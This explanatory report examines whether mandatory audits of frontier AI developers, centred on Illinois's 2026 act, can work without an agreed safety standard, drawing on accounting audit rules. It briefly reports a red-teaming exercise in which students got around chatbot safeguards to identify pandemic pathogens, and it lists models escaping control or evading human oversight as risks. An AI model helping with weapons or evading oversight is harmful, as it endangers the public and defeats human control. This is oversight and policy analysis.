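# Whether mandatory audits of frontier AI developers can work without an agreed safety standard

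## What an audit is and which laws require one of AI developers

In an audit, an independent outsider compares what an organisation has done or reported with stated criteria and writes a conclusion for people who cannot check for themselves. Most large companies have their accounts audited every year. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require a yearly audit of how companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models manage the risk of severe harm. The requirement takes effect in 2028. Technology trade groups opposed it, partly because there is no agreement yet on what a developer must do to count as safe.

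### The five parts of an audit

In an audit of a company's accounts, the auditor examines the accounts that the directors have drawn up. The criteria are the accounting rules, which settle, for instance, when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor collects evidence such as bank confirmations, invoices and a count of the stock in the warehouse. The auditor must be independent, with no stake in the company and no fee that depends on a favourable conclusion. The conclusion goes to shareholders and lenders, who cannot check the evidence themselves.

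An exercise that lacks any one of these five parts is not an audit. It is an endorsement if it lacks evidence, and an internal review if it lacks independence. Without criteria, the auditor can offer only an opinion, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts without either making a mistake.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for all five elements. An outside firm examines whether a developer has complied with the act's section on safety policies, which supplies the criteria. The firm gets access to any materials it reasonably needs, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish the report with redactions.

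Criteria are different from auditing standards, which are rules for how auditors plan their work, how much evidence they gather and how they word a report. Accounting has separate rulebooks for the two. The Illinois act's requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" covers how they conduct the audit and doesn't set how safe a model must be.

Supporters of AI audits rely heavily on a comparison with accounting. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from an advocacy group, points out that accounting firms risk their reputations on every set of books they sign, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's. The comparison is fair up to a point, but concern for reputation only keeps auditors careful if bad audits are later exposed. Enron's bankruptcy exposed the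 bad audit, whereas a developer with weak safeguards may go for years without an accident, and its auditor would look no worse than a careful one.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and certification

People often use "audit" loosely for several related activities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them all as third-party assessment, which covers any arrangement where outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. However, these activities need different things to work.

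A model evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks and record how well it performs, for example how many steps of a simulated cyberattack it completes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements with five companies to evaluate their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules. An evaluation can stop at the measurement, so nobody has to decide beforehand what result would be acceptable.

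In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make the system fail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help untrained people create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. Their success proved that a weakness existed, but a failed attempt would have proved much less, since a better attacker might still get through.

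A certifying body checks whether a product or company meets a published standard and issues a certificate if it does. For instance, a firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has satisfied an outside body that its management of information security meets that international standard. The certifier normally carries out an audit first, but an audit need not lead to a certificate. An auditor can instead describe where a company departed from the criteria and let readers judge how much it matters. Certification is impossible without an agreed standard, but it is much less clear that audits need one.

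A developer might promise to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and to hold back any model that crosses a set limit. An evaluator would run the test, while an auditor would check whether the company ran it before release and on the version it released, and what managers did with the result.

CSIS discusses the audit clause that California dropped in 2025 under the heading of third-party evaluations, but the committee's analysis describes a narrower yearly check on whether developers had followed their own protocols. An auditor might have done that check without testing a model. Illinois distinguishes audits from evaluations, requiring large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's risks and also to undergo the audit.

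### Frontier developers and their safety policies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a test that a company can apply to itself, and they have mostly settled on computing power. The Illinois act sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

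California's 2025 law uses the same two figures. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the revenue test, arguing that the law should apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Their letter, which appears in the floor analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The governor's expert group had given a similar warning. If they are right, audits limited to companies above the revenue threshold would miss some of the developers that most need auditing, however well the audits were done.

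A safety policy is a published document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The Illinois and California laws call it a "frontier AI framework". Bills from 2025 often used the name "safety and security protocol", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in a comparison of three of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have similar documents.

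Illinois counts a risk as severe only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The policy has to describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and what it then does about it, but the developer chooses the threshold. California's legislative analysts noted the same feature in their state's bill, which they wrote "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

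### How audit duties entered and left the law

Legislators in California and New York tried to write audits into law before Illinois succeeded.

| Date | Measure | Audit duty for developers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California SB 1047, vetoed | Third-party auditing of risk assessments and safeguards |
| July 2025 | California SB 53, committee version | Yearly, from 2030 |
| September 2025 | California SB 53, as signed | None |
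| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as signed | None |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois SB 315, signed | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| 9 September 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed | None, but rules on who may audit |
| December 2026 | California Assure Act, proposed | Outside auditors placed inside developers |

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessments. The legislature's second attempt, SB 53, was a lighter bill focused on transparency. In July 2025, the Assembly committee added the audit requirement to the bill and delayed its start until 2030, to give what it called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee had therefore already accepted part of what trade groups would later argue about Illinois.

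Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the audit clause despite the delay. The floor analysis lists the removal first among thirteen changes but gives no reason for it. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so the audit requirement seems to have been dropped as part of a general softening of the bill. The Assembly passed the bill a week later by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. California developers now have to say whether they used outside assessors, but they do not have to use any.

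Like California, New York ended up requiring disclosure instead of audits. The RAISE Act required regular third-party audits while it was in committee, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of the bill, reported at the time. The requirement was gone by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but accounts differ on when it was removed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state first passed the requirement and then quietly removed it during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. CSIS places it only in the initial version of the bill, where it met fierce opposition. The Carnegie Endowment's comparison, published a month after the legislature's June 2025 vote, mentions audits in Michigan's bill but not in New York's, which suggests the requirement was removed before the vote.

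Illinois followed the same template and kept the audit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the audit as the prominent exception. Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which the law covers, endorsed the bill. Illinois allowed about eighteen months between signature and the first date on which the duty applies, far less than California's committee had allowed. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accountants' trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, describes Illinois as the first American government to order such an audit.

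The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three states and finds common ground in transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable case for beginning with disclosure, but it is also a reason to doubt that an agreed safety standard will arrive soon or stay current. Waiting for one would probably delay audits for a long time.

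The two California laws of September 2026 concern the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Both define a covered audit by reference to compliance with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), and neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The Assure Act would go further by placing outside safety auditors inside the major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed similar duties, and a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, had been released by late July 2026.

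### Which part is missing

Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature because certified auditors, auditing methods and accepted safety standards did not yet exist. They argued that audits conducted without these would confuse readers and damage developers' reputations without improving safety.

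If that is right, the lack of an agreed safety standard affects the criteria, one of the five parts of an audit. The shortage of certified auditors instead affects who does the work, and the shortage of methods affects how they gather and weigh evidence. An auditor working under the Illinois act will still have some criteria, because the act lists what a safety policy must cover and requires the developer to comply with the policy it has published. But the auditor will have no standard from outside the company for how much safety is enough.

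## What an agreed safety standard would consist of

People who object that there is no agreed safety standard could mean that any of five things is missing: a limit on acceptable risk, a list of practices that every developer must follow, an accepted way of measuring what a model can do, rules for carrying out the audit, or a body that decides who may audit. Some of these are much more developed than others. For more than twenty years, accountants have had rules for auditing almost any subject, but nobody has agreed how much risk from an AI model is too much. Accountants also have a test for whether they can audit something that has no official standard, and it helps show which of the five gaps would prevent an audit.

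### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose a developer estimates that its new model would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by one in 100,000. No law or industry agreement settles whether the company may release it. The Illinois act defines which harms count as severe, but not how likely such a harm must be before a developer has to stop.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a shared limit. Its chapter on safety and security covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. Companies that sign the code must divide each risk into tiers, decide in advance which tiers are unacceptable, and hold back or restrict any model that reaches an unacceptable tier. But each company defines its own tiers, so two companies could both comply while releasing models that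 differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body whose members build these models, leaves the question open too. In the Forum's view, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on factors such as where the company deploys the model. That is reasonable, since a model available only to vetted laboratories is less dangerous than the same model available to everyone, but it gives an auditor no standard for judging the company's decision. Agreement seems furthest along for chemical and biological weapons, which governments have studied for decades.

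Proposals for federal law have the same gap. OpenAI published one in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that the company had never defined "severe risk". The proposed duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend on that term, as does liability for harm.

### Which practices a developer must follow

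One developer might let several hundred researchers copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while another requires two people to approve each copy. An auditor could record this difference, but would need a rule about who may copy weights to call the first developer's security deficient.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known formal standard for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and correct its own faults, but the organisation decides which risks to accept. The standard applies as readily to a bank that scores loan applications as to a frontier developer, so a certificate is good evidence that a developer follows an orderly process but weak evidence that its model weights are protected from theft.

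The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) advises that ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is not suitable to audit against until the company has turned it into specific control objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI, has the same general design, so companies would presumably have to do the same with it.

The EU code deals more directly with frontier models. Signatories must protect model weights against outside attackers and insiders, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and much of the code leaves the details to the company. For instance, it calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying how much that is.

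The Frontier Model Forum has issued four technical reports, on risk thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessments. They mostly describe what member companies do or have considered doing. In August 2025 the Forum wrote that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". The following month NIST, the US standards agency, was working on a general standard for testing AI. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, because much of the outline suited narrower systems better. By mid-2026 developers had several lists of practices to choose from, but these didn't amount to one standard because, as Khan points out, the voluntary commitments, the EU code and the state laws share neither definitions nor reporting formats.

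A single list might not stay useful for long. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year. One of its examples is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that combined many copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. People had assumed that a model that only produced text couldn't do this, so no internal audit had tested for it. The example is mainly an argument against lists of specific tests, because a rule that developers must test the same version they release would not have needed to change after AutoGPT.

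### How to measure what a model can do

Two competent evaluators can test the same model for skill at cyberattacks and get different results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, changing the model's settings or slightly rewording a task can alter the model's performance. It may also be unclear what a test measures. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model searches for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and success might reflect real skill at cyberattacks or only skill at solving puzzles. The Forum concludes that without technical standards, different assessors' results are difficult to compare.

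*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) found no standards for the quality of such evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has since completed a best-practice document, which its British member, AISI (2026), describes as the network's first. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or test safeguards by attacking them. It refers readers to other documents, including one from NIST, for the difficulties of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. An auditor of a frontier developer would need much of what the document omits, because the hard questions are usually whether the safeguards work and what a score implies.

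Measurement is weakest for loss of control and for self-improvement, where AI speeds up its own development. Khan finds no accepted measure of either, and no agreed evaluation methods even for cyberattacks and weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests some models before release, is the obvious candidate to develop these measures and methods, and OpenAI has proposed that it should. But CAISI would develop them with the companies whose models it measures, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous.

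Even an agreed measurement may not be a good one. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the measure of bias auditors must use. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, credits the rule with making results comparable across organisations. However, experts still dispute whether the measure reveals much, and Bogen considers the audits poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

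### How to carry out the audit

Rules for conducting the audit itself are much better developed. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is the international standard for auditing anything other than past financial information. American accountants have close equivalents in *AT Section 101*, issued by the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies, and in the accounting profession's own newer rules. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2016 that the profession's rules are based on ISAE 3000, and in May 2026 that the profession was considering revisions to them. Any of these would probably count as the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires.

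General auditing rules do not specify what evidence about an AI model is enough, so auditors must use their own judgement. For example, to confirm that a developer ran its biological weapons tests on the version it released, an auditor could read the developer's test report, inspect the computer logs or run the tests again. These methods would justify very different degrees of confidence.

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI models, has written an AI-specific standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist of disclosures. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest rules of scientific journals and medical bodies and finds it much looser. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether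 they have just left such a job or are about to start one. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still listed "No" for simultaneous employment.

Accountants' rules are stricter on this point. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to follow an ethics code that covers recent service with a client, family relationships and long association, or rules at least as demanding. An AI evaluator could adopt those rules before anyone agrees on how safe a model should be.

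Two other documents cover parts of the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors given continuing access to work inside a developer. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant business with the developers, but the letter isn't binding. In Europe, draft rules would let the regulator's evaluators examine model weights and hosting systems, and would give them every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed this because testing a model only through its public interface can miss serious risks. The draft covers only the European Commission's own powers, so it wouldn't give a private auditor in Illinois any access.

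### Who may audit

A large accounting firm with no AI researchers and a small laboratory of former OpenAI staff could both offer to audit a frontier developer. The accounting firm would know how to gather evidence but might misread the safety tests, while the laboratory would understand the tests but might never have audited anything. There is no established accreditation for frontier safety audits to help a developer choose between them.

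ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier that meets them has shown that it can check an AI management system, but not that it can judge the quality of a biological weapons test. California's laws of September 2026 take some steps towards designating and registering auditors within the state. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new accrediting body, on the grounds that companies currently produce their own evaluations or select the vendors who do.

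Accreditation would not by itself produce qualified auditors. Khan writes that a pool of outsiders qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". The general auditing rules offer a partial solution, since an audit team can bring in outside experts as long as the lead auditor understands enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. An accounting firm could therefore hire a laboratory to provide the technical expertise.

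### How accountants audit without an official standard

Accountants regularly audit subjects that have no official standard. ICAEW gives the example of a company's compliance with its own code of conduct, and lists a company's own criteria among those that auditors can use for its risk management. Before accepting such work, they check that the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 has five tests:

- Relevance: the result helps the intended readers make decisions.
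- Completeness: the criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who use the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the criteria don't bias the result.
- Understandability: the intended readers can understand the result.

The PCAOB text has four tests: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality and measurability to reliability, so the main difference is that the PCAOB text has no separate test of understandability.

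None of these tests requires everyone to agree on the criteria. The PCAOB text expressly allows more than one suitable set. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, while another might count repeat purchases over three months. Both rulebooks accept criteria from laws and expert bodies. They also accept criteria written for a single audit, which the PCAOB text allows the audited company to write itself.

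Auditors ordinarily presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from experts who consulted openly, but they must check criteria that a company writes for itself against each test of suitability. Readers must be able to see the criteria. ISAE 3000 also rules out specially written criteria that would make the report misleading, and auditors must consider who chose the criteria and how much room that left for bias.

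The Illinois audit falls between the two cases, because the law requires a developer to follow its policy but the developer writes most of that policy. An auditor could reasonably presume that the topics listed in the statute are suitable, but it would be unwise to presume the same of everything the developer has written under them.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, proposes a similar method, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. This also requires claims specific enough for evidence to contradict.

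### A precise clause and a vague one

Two invented clauses from a safety policy show how the five tests work. The precise clause reads: "Before releasing a model to the public, we will run the Alder biology test on the final version. If the model scores above 60%, we will not release it until our head of safety has signed a report showing that our safeguards blocked at least 95% of the attacks in our published test set." The vague clause reads: "We will take appropriate steps to assess biological risk, and will release a model only when we are satisfied that we have adequately reduced it."

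| Test | Precise clause | Vague clause |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes: readers learn whether a dangerous score delayed a release | Fails: readers learn only that the company was satisfied |
| Completeness | Passes for public releases, but omits models the company uses internally | Fails: it names no test, score or safeguard |
| Reliability | Passes: two auditors would check the same logs, scores and signature | Fails: two auditors could disagree about "appropriate" and "adequately" |
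| Neutrality | Uncertain: the company chose the test and the pass mark | Fails: the company judges its own success |
| Understandability | Passes if the company explains what the Alder test measures | Fails: readers will interpret "adequately" differently |

The precise clause would probably be suitable, although the auditor would have some questions. The criterion is biased if the company picked 60% after seeing its new model score 58%, but the auditor has much less reason to worry if the company fixed the figure a year earlier and published its reasons. The clause also omits internal use, which matters because a model can be stolen or escape control before its release. The auditor could address this by stating that the report covers only public releases, which is more honest than calling it an audit of biological safety.

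The clause would be just as easy to audit if the company raised its limit from 60% to 95%. The five tests don't directly measure whether a limit is strict enough. The ban on misleading reports gives some protection, since an auditor should reject a headline that the model is safe if it rests on a very lax limit, but the ban doesn't establish a better limit.

An auditor following the PCAOB text should refuse to audit against the vague clause, because practitioners may not use criteria too subjective or vague for reasonably consistent measurement. For laws with the same defect, ICAEW suggests that the auditor consider whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply. If they could, the company's managers write down how they have applied the law and why, and the auditor uses their explanation alongside the law. A developer could do the same with its policy by specifying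 that "appropriate steps" means the Alder test on the final version. This would give the auditor something to check, but it would also give the company another chance to choose the criteria it is audited against.

### Which gaps prevent an audit

An audit is possible without an agreed risk limit, but readers will learn only part of what they need to judge whether to worry about the model. The auditor can conclude that a developer kept to its own limit of 60%, but has no agreed basis for concluding that 60% is safe.

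Without a common list of practices, auditors can still check a developer against its own policy if that policy is specific. If the policy is vague and the law is no more precise, they have nothing to audit against. The lack of a common list matters more when an audit goes beyond the developer's own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as verifying developers' claims about safety and security and evaluating their systems and practices "against relevant standards". Auditors can start verifying claims now, but someone must choose the standards before they can evaluate practices.

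An auditor cannot check a developer's promise to pause when a model "could escape human control" if the developer names no test for this. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor limit the audit to the parts that have suitable criteria, as long as the report makes its scope clear. An auditor who discovers after starting that suitable criteria are missing must consider withdrawing. If the auditor continues, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

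Under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, an auditor who sees beforehand that the criteria are unsuitable and that the company won't fix them must turn the work down unless the law compels it. A report the law compels in those circumstances can't claim to follow the standard. The Illinois act puts its duty on developers, so accounting firms seem free to refuse. A developer with a vague policy might then have to hire a firm from outside the accounting profession, which would give readers of the audit report reason to ask why.

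Audits can be done despite the shortage of AI-specific auditing rules and the lack of accreditation. Without specific rules, however, one auditor may rerun tests that another only reads about, which makes their reports hard to compare. The lack of accreditation also leaves the developer that pays the auditor to decide whether the auditor is competent. General auditing rules forbid a firm to accept work that its team isn't competent to do, so a shortage of people who understand frontier models could prevent audits even with a complete safety standard.

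## Audits that check a developer against its own safety policy

A policy-compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety policy. The developer has already written the criteria, so the audit can go ahead without a shared safety standard. Most of the audit that Illinois will require checks this kind of compliance. Such an audit can catch a developer breaking its commitments, but a developer that commits to little can pass easily.

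### How an auditor tests a promise

The auditor first lists the commitments in the policy, which usually make up only part of the document. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the company promises to share its unredacted risk reports, which assess the overall danger of its models, with at least 200 employees. The auditor would list that promise but leave out the goals in the company's published safety roadmap, because the company describes them as "not hard commitments". The auditor also leaves out sentences about what a company "may" do, because the company can't break them.

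The auditor then rewrites each commitment as a statement that evidence could disprove. Anthropic's promise might become "At least 200 employees could open the unredacted version of every risk report the company completed in 2028." This exposes ambiguities, such as whether contractors count as employees. The auditor should settle them before looking at the evidence, because once the evidence is in, the developer will be tempted to pick whichever reading it passes.

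The auditor then checks the records. A developer releases only a few models a year, so the auditor can check every release, but other events are too frequent to check one by one. Suppose a policy requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, and staff made 4,000 copies in a year. If 5% of the copies lacked a second approval, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If one copy in 1,000 lacked it, the chance would be about 6%. For rare failures that could do great harm, the auditor would do better to search all the logs by computer. The auditor should draw the sample from the system's log of copies rather than the compliance team's file of approvals, because an unapproved copy wouldn't appear in that file.

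Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. A signed release form shows that a manager approved the release, but the engineers may tell the auditor that the manager signed before the test results came in. The auditor would then check their account against the times on the form and the results, because people misremember and some want to protect their employer.

The auditor then decides which departures from the policy matter. In October 2024, on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. An auditor would probably agree about the delay, but might well call the weak testing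 a material deviation, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can miss a dangerous capability.

The auditor reports which commitments the developer kept, which it broke, and the evidence for each finding. These findings cover only whether the developer followed its own policy, so readers can't learn from them whether the policy's limits are strict enough.

### What the Illinois audit covers

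Law firms disagree about the scope of the Illinois audit. DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini both describe an audit of compliance with the act's requirements on safety policies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that covers the developer's internal controls and all its obligations under the act. Hooper Lundy's lawyers describe the widest scope, writing of audits "evaluating model risks, safety controls, and mitigation measures".

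The text supports something close to the narrow reading. The Illinois General Assembly ordered an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, titled "Frontier AI framework". The duties to report safety incidents to the state, file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so they fall outside the audit. But besides requiring developers to have a policy and follow it, Section 10 covers the reports they publish with new models and the summaries they send the state about risks from internal use, and it bans materially false statements.

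Levi and colleagues are right that the auditor must also assess internal controls. Hooper Lundy's description would suit a comprehensive audit better, since Section 10 does not require the auditor to judge independently how dangerous a model is. The legislature went further than Representative Daniel Didech had proposed a year earlier. Under his bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), the auditor would have assessed only whether the developer had complied with its own protocol.

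From 1 January 2028, a large developer's policy must describe its approach to ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards when a model reaches them
- reviewing those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
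- updating the policy
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the policy
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight

The act mostly requires developers to describe their approach and sets no minimum. A company could probably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it brings in outsiders when it considers them useful. The first item could become more demanding over time without Illinois amending the act. If a recognised standard appears and a developer adopts it in its policy, the auditor will have to check the developer against it.

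Some of the criteria come from the statute itself, and developers can't weaken those by rewriting their policies.

| Duty in Section 10 | Who sets the criteria | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published policy | The developer, on the ten topics | Test results, approvals and access logs |
| Review the policy every year | The act | Dated records of the review |
| Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The act, though "material" takes judgement | Successive versions of the policy |
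| Publish a report before or with each new model | The act, which lists the contents | Times of release and publication |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The act (every three months) or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Dates and contents of the summaries |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The act, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Public claims against internal evidence |

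The ban on false statements may be the most useful of these, because it covers claims that a developer makes outside its policy. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one of its safety goals early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and had compared the system with the outsiders it pays to do the same. The goal was never a binding commitment, but the announcement is a statement about how Anthropic manages severe risk. Under the Illinois act, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the comparison.

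Internal controls are the checks that a company runs on itself, such as software that blocks a release until someone has entered the required test results. DLA Piper points out that the act doesn't define the term, though it does require the auditor to look at whether the developer has appointed senior people with real power to carry out the policy. If a chief executive could overrule the head of safety without recording a reason, the auditor could describe this arrangement but would have no criterion in the act for calling it inadequate, and the developer's policy might not provide one either. Accountants have general frameworks for judging internal controls and would probably adapt one. The lack of a shared standard affects this assessment more than any other part of the Illinois audit.

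### Who does the audit and who can read it

Illinois doesn't license auditors. A firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists could qualify, and so could a small laboratory. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. The act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services or keeping the same client for decades. Accountants' ethics codes address both problems, but a firm outside the profession may not have adopted one.

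Auditors' access includes the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Strict limits on these could conflict with general auditing rules on recording the evidence for conclusions. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct access to models, so auditors would be wise to negotiate both before they accept the work.

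In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also disclose the methods, the kinds of information reviewed, and the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", which leaves much to the auditor's judgement. It also sets no deadline for finishing the report.

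Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must normally explain each redaction. The developer therefore decides first what anyone outside the company can read. As DLA Piper notes, no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. However, the act exempts full reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them.

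Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers can face penalties for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document or failing to follow their own policies. A critical report is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general most of the evidence for a case. The act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. Developers may eventually be able to avoid the Illinois audit by complying with a federal law that the state has designated. Wilson Sonsini notes that the federal law would need to match the state's audit requirements as well as its rules on incidents.

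### Vague promises and weak ones

Such an audit can be no stricter than the policy it checks, and most policies commit developers to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a version revised in 2026, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments were possible.

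The study scored companies' written policies, not their behaviour, and a company with a thin policy may do more in private than it promises. The scores also involve judgement, and Anthropic's is for a policy it has since replaced. But a policy-compliance audit depends on the written promises. The study found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify.

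The study also scored the companies' commitments to audits. Eight of the twelve received some credit for outside audits or reviews:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic had firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their own safety policies. OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of its compliance with the policy as a whole. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The Illinois audit will therefore be a new obligation for most of the developers it covers.

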